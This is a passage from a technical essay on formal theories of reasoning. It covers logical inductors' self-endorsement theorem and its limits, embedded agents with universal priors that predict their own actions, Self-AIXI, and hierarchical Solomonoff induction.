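The gradual rise of Aₙ prevents a contradiction. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes it as giving the reasoner only limited-precision access to its future beliefs. Let φₙ be "my price for this sentence on day f(n) will be at most 0.5", and let pₙ be 0.5. If the later price is above 0.5, φₙ is false, so the left side of the inequality is zero. With a sharp cutoff, the reasoner would therefore have to be nearly certain that the later price won't exceed 0.5, and so nearly certain of φₙ. It would then expect the later price to be near 1, which would make φₙ false. With a gradual cutoff, the later price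 can be slightly above 0.5, where Aₙ is close to zero, and the contradiction doesn't arise.

The theorem is stronger than the self-endorsement of an ordinary prior because it concerns beliefs that will change through further thinking as well as new data. But both sides of the inequality are expected values computed from the reasoner's current prices, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the later beliefs will be accurate. (Other theorems in the paper concern accuracy.) The theorem is also uninformative if the reasoner considers a later price above pₙ very unlikely, since both sides are then near zero, and it doesn't specify the day on which the trust begins. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their convergence bounds are poor and that the algorithm is impractical.

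"Logical Induction" also proves that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. A logical inductor could therefore give "1 + 1 = 3" a probability of 0.99 every day for the first million days. Reichenbach's vindication of induction had the same defect, because it too justified a method only by its behavior in the limit and so allowed any estimates over a finite period.

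A logical inductor therefore passes the test of self-endorsement in the long run. It also has a guarantee that doesn't presuppose its own probabilities, and unlike M's, this guarantee applies to a computable method. The guarantee doesn't separate good logical inductors from bad ones over any finite period, since the early prices and the weights on the traders can be chosen freely.

### Predicting one's own actions

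AIXI predicts its observations but treats its own actions as choices made from outside the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes agents with a Solomonoff prior over whole universes, each containing the agent. These agents predict their own actions along with everything else. Reflective oracles ensure that the true universe is among those the agents consider.

Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose it plays the prisoner's dilemma above against a possible copy of itself, and gives probability s to the copy making the same choice. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.75s, and defecting has an expected payoff of 0.25s + (1 − s), so cooperating is better if s is above 2/3. The paper argues that a universal prior gives more weight to universes with similar agents, because a program can describe two similar agents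 more briefly than two different ones. That seems right as a tendency, but whether s starts at 0.6 or 0.7 depends on the universal machine, so two agents with universal priors might make opposite choices.

The paper proves that its agents converge to what it calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, where each agent's behavior is nearly the best response according to its own beliefs. This is again self-endorsement, but for several agents at once. The agents' predictions also have a guarantee that doesn't presuppose the prior, since dominance applies to universes as it does to sequences. But the weights on universes and the oracle are still free choices, and an agent in equilibrium can still be dogmatic and wrong about actions it never takes.

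Wyeth and colleagues study a related agent called Self-AIXI, which picks each action assuming that it will later act as it predicts. Earlier work had assumed that the resulting policy belongs to the class of policies the agent considers. They prove that it does, given a reflective oracle, but say that gaps remain in the argument that Self-AIXI comes to act like AIXI.

### Learning which prior to use

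If the weights are free, we might be able to learn them. Young's hierarchical Solomonoff induction places a hyperprior (a prior over priors) on all universal machines and updates it using a collection of separate sequences. After each sequence, the machines that predicted it well gain weight relative to the rest. Young describes this as a Solomonoff predictor updating its universal machine to suit the data.

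The dominance guarantee also holds for the hyperprior. If the hyperprior gives weight 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ to a machine that generates the sequences independently, the total excess loss is at most 500 bits, however many sequences arrive. Over 10,000 sequences, that is an average of at most 0.05 bits per sequence. Ordinary Solomonoff induction could read the sequences joined end to end, but it might then learn from their order, which the hierarchical version ignores.

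The scheme is still uncomputable, and it passes the same two tests as M. It does no better on the third, because by Young's theorem the badly biased priors are averages too. The free choice moves from the machine to the hyperprior. Data can correct a bad hyperprior, but if the hyperprior gives the right generator a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, the correction may take a million bits of evidence.
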